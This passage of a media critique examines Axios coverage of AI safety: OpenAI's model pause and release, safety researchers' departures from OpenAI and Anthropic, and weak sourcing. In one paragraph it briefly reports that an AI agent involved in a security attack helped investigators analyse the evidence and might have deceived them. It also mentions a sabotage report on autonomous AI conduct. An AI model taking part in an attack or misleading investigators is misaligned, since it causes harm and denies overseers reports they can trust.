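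But the item doesn't mention the August pause or what the framework requires once a model is critical. Restricted access may have been a reasonable safeguard, but without knowing the requirement, readers can't tell whether OpenAI was following its policy or making an exception to it. Allen (2026) reported for Axios AM, in *Benefits get budgeted*, that OpenAI released Astra the next day, sixteen days after announcing the pause, and billed it as the world's "most intelligent and aligned model".

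The same issue of AI+ covered OpenAI's security failure at Hugging Face much better. Independent researchers had spent six days on OpenAI's premises, and Axios reported that they had relied on AI agents to analyse the evidence, including one that had taken part in the attack. The researchers didn't think that agent had deceived them, but they had no way to be sure.

On 12 September the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace of development, even if it meant somewhat less growth. Berkowitz (2026) covered this promise for Axios in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, a headline that reads as if the companies had already slowed down.

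### Why safety staff leave

A departing safety researcher can tell the public things that aren't in a policy document, such as whether the company gave the safety team the resources it needed. But people also leave for money or a better job, or because they quarreled with a manager. Axios has covered such departures since at least May 2024, when Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI. They had led its superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people.

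Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands*, whose text names no writer, quoted Leike's criticism that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". It also reported the reply from Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that the company was willing to delay releases. Scott Rosenberg's follow-up on 20 May, *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit*, quoted Leike at greater length, including his complaint that the team was sometimes "struggling for compute" (computing power).

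That complaint could be checked, because in July 2023 OpenAI had publicly promised the superalignment effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Neither story mentions the promise, so the dispute reads as one about OpenAI's culture rather than about whether the company had kept its word.

Rosenberg concluded that the departures might point to a wider split, but that it was "at least as likely" that they were "the last gasp of dissent" over OpenAI's strategy of speed. They weren't the last gasp, as more safety leaders left afterward. Gizmodo's list includes Miles Brundage in October 2024, Andrea Vallone a year later, and Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, in 2026.

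Morrone edited the AI+ issue of 12 February 2026, which led with researchers quitting Anthropic and OpenAI. The text doesn't show who wrote the item. Axios reported that one researcher had left Anthropic partly to write poetry and another had left OpenAI over "ethical concerns", but it didn't name either or say what the concerns were. Axios gave more space to a technology investor's alarm and an entrepreneur's viral post, neither of which is evidence about safety work inside the companies. The most solid news, credited to the columnist Casey Newton, came further down. OpenAI had dissolved its mission alignment team, whose job was to ensure that advanced AI benefits humanity.

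The item also misdescribes Anthropic's "sabotage report". According to one sentence, the report showed that AI could be used in crimes such as making chemical weapons, but according to the next, it looked at what AI might do without human intervention. Morrone should have caught the contradiction, since a criminal using a chatbot is a case of human intervention.

By August 2026, Joshua Achiam, the former head of the mission alignment team, had also left OpenAI. So had Heidecke, head of ethics Chloé Bakalar, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led AI safety teams. Axios gave two quite different impressions of these exits within a week.

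The first came on 14 August in Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*. The text has no byline but lists Mills as the contact for tips. It grouped the safety leaders with other departing executives, including the chief revenue officer and Altman's deputy. An unnamed source said the departures were seen as "a long-overdue clearing of underperforming leadership".

Axios shouldn't have printed that without more support. The writer doesn't say whether the source meant the sales executives, the safety staff or everyone. Readers also don't learn whether the source worked for OpenAI or had a reason to flatter those who remained. The story leaves four people with public reputations under suspicion of having been bad at their jobs, and includes no reply from any of them. The writer later cites a Wired report on a messy reorganisation of OpenAI's alignment teams, which suggests a different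 reason for leaving, but doesn't compare the two explanations.

Five days later, the issue Morrone edited named the same four people in its item on OpenAI's pause. This time it mentioned their departures right after Freedman's argument that more researchers would have left without a pause. The item doesn't quote any of the four or say why they left, but a reader would naturally infer from the placement that they left because they were worried about safety.

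Both explanations could be partly true. OpenAI was losing senior people from several departments, which counts against treating every safety departure as a protest. To show a problem specific to the safety teams, a reporter would need to know their size and whether their members left at a higher rate than other employees. None of these stories includes those figures.

A resignation is better evidence when the employee explains it publicly. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September with a warning about unsafe development (MPR News, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, 2026). Mills then interviewed him for Axios and revealed in *Scoop* (2026) that he had given up his equity to leave. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he told Mills. Giving up the equity doesn't prove him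 right, but it makes self-interest a less likely motive.

In the 2 October issue of AI+ by Fried and Mills, Maria Curi reported that several of Coxon's colleagues had endorsed his concerns while still working at Anthropic. Curi also reported that OpenAI had just fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, a sign that staff who stay may have less freedom to speak. A day later, in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, Constantin (2026) reported for The Next Web that David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, had quit and argued in The Atlantic that AI laboratories should operate like nuclear plants.
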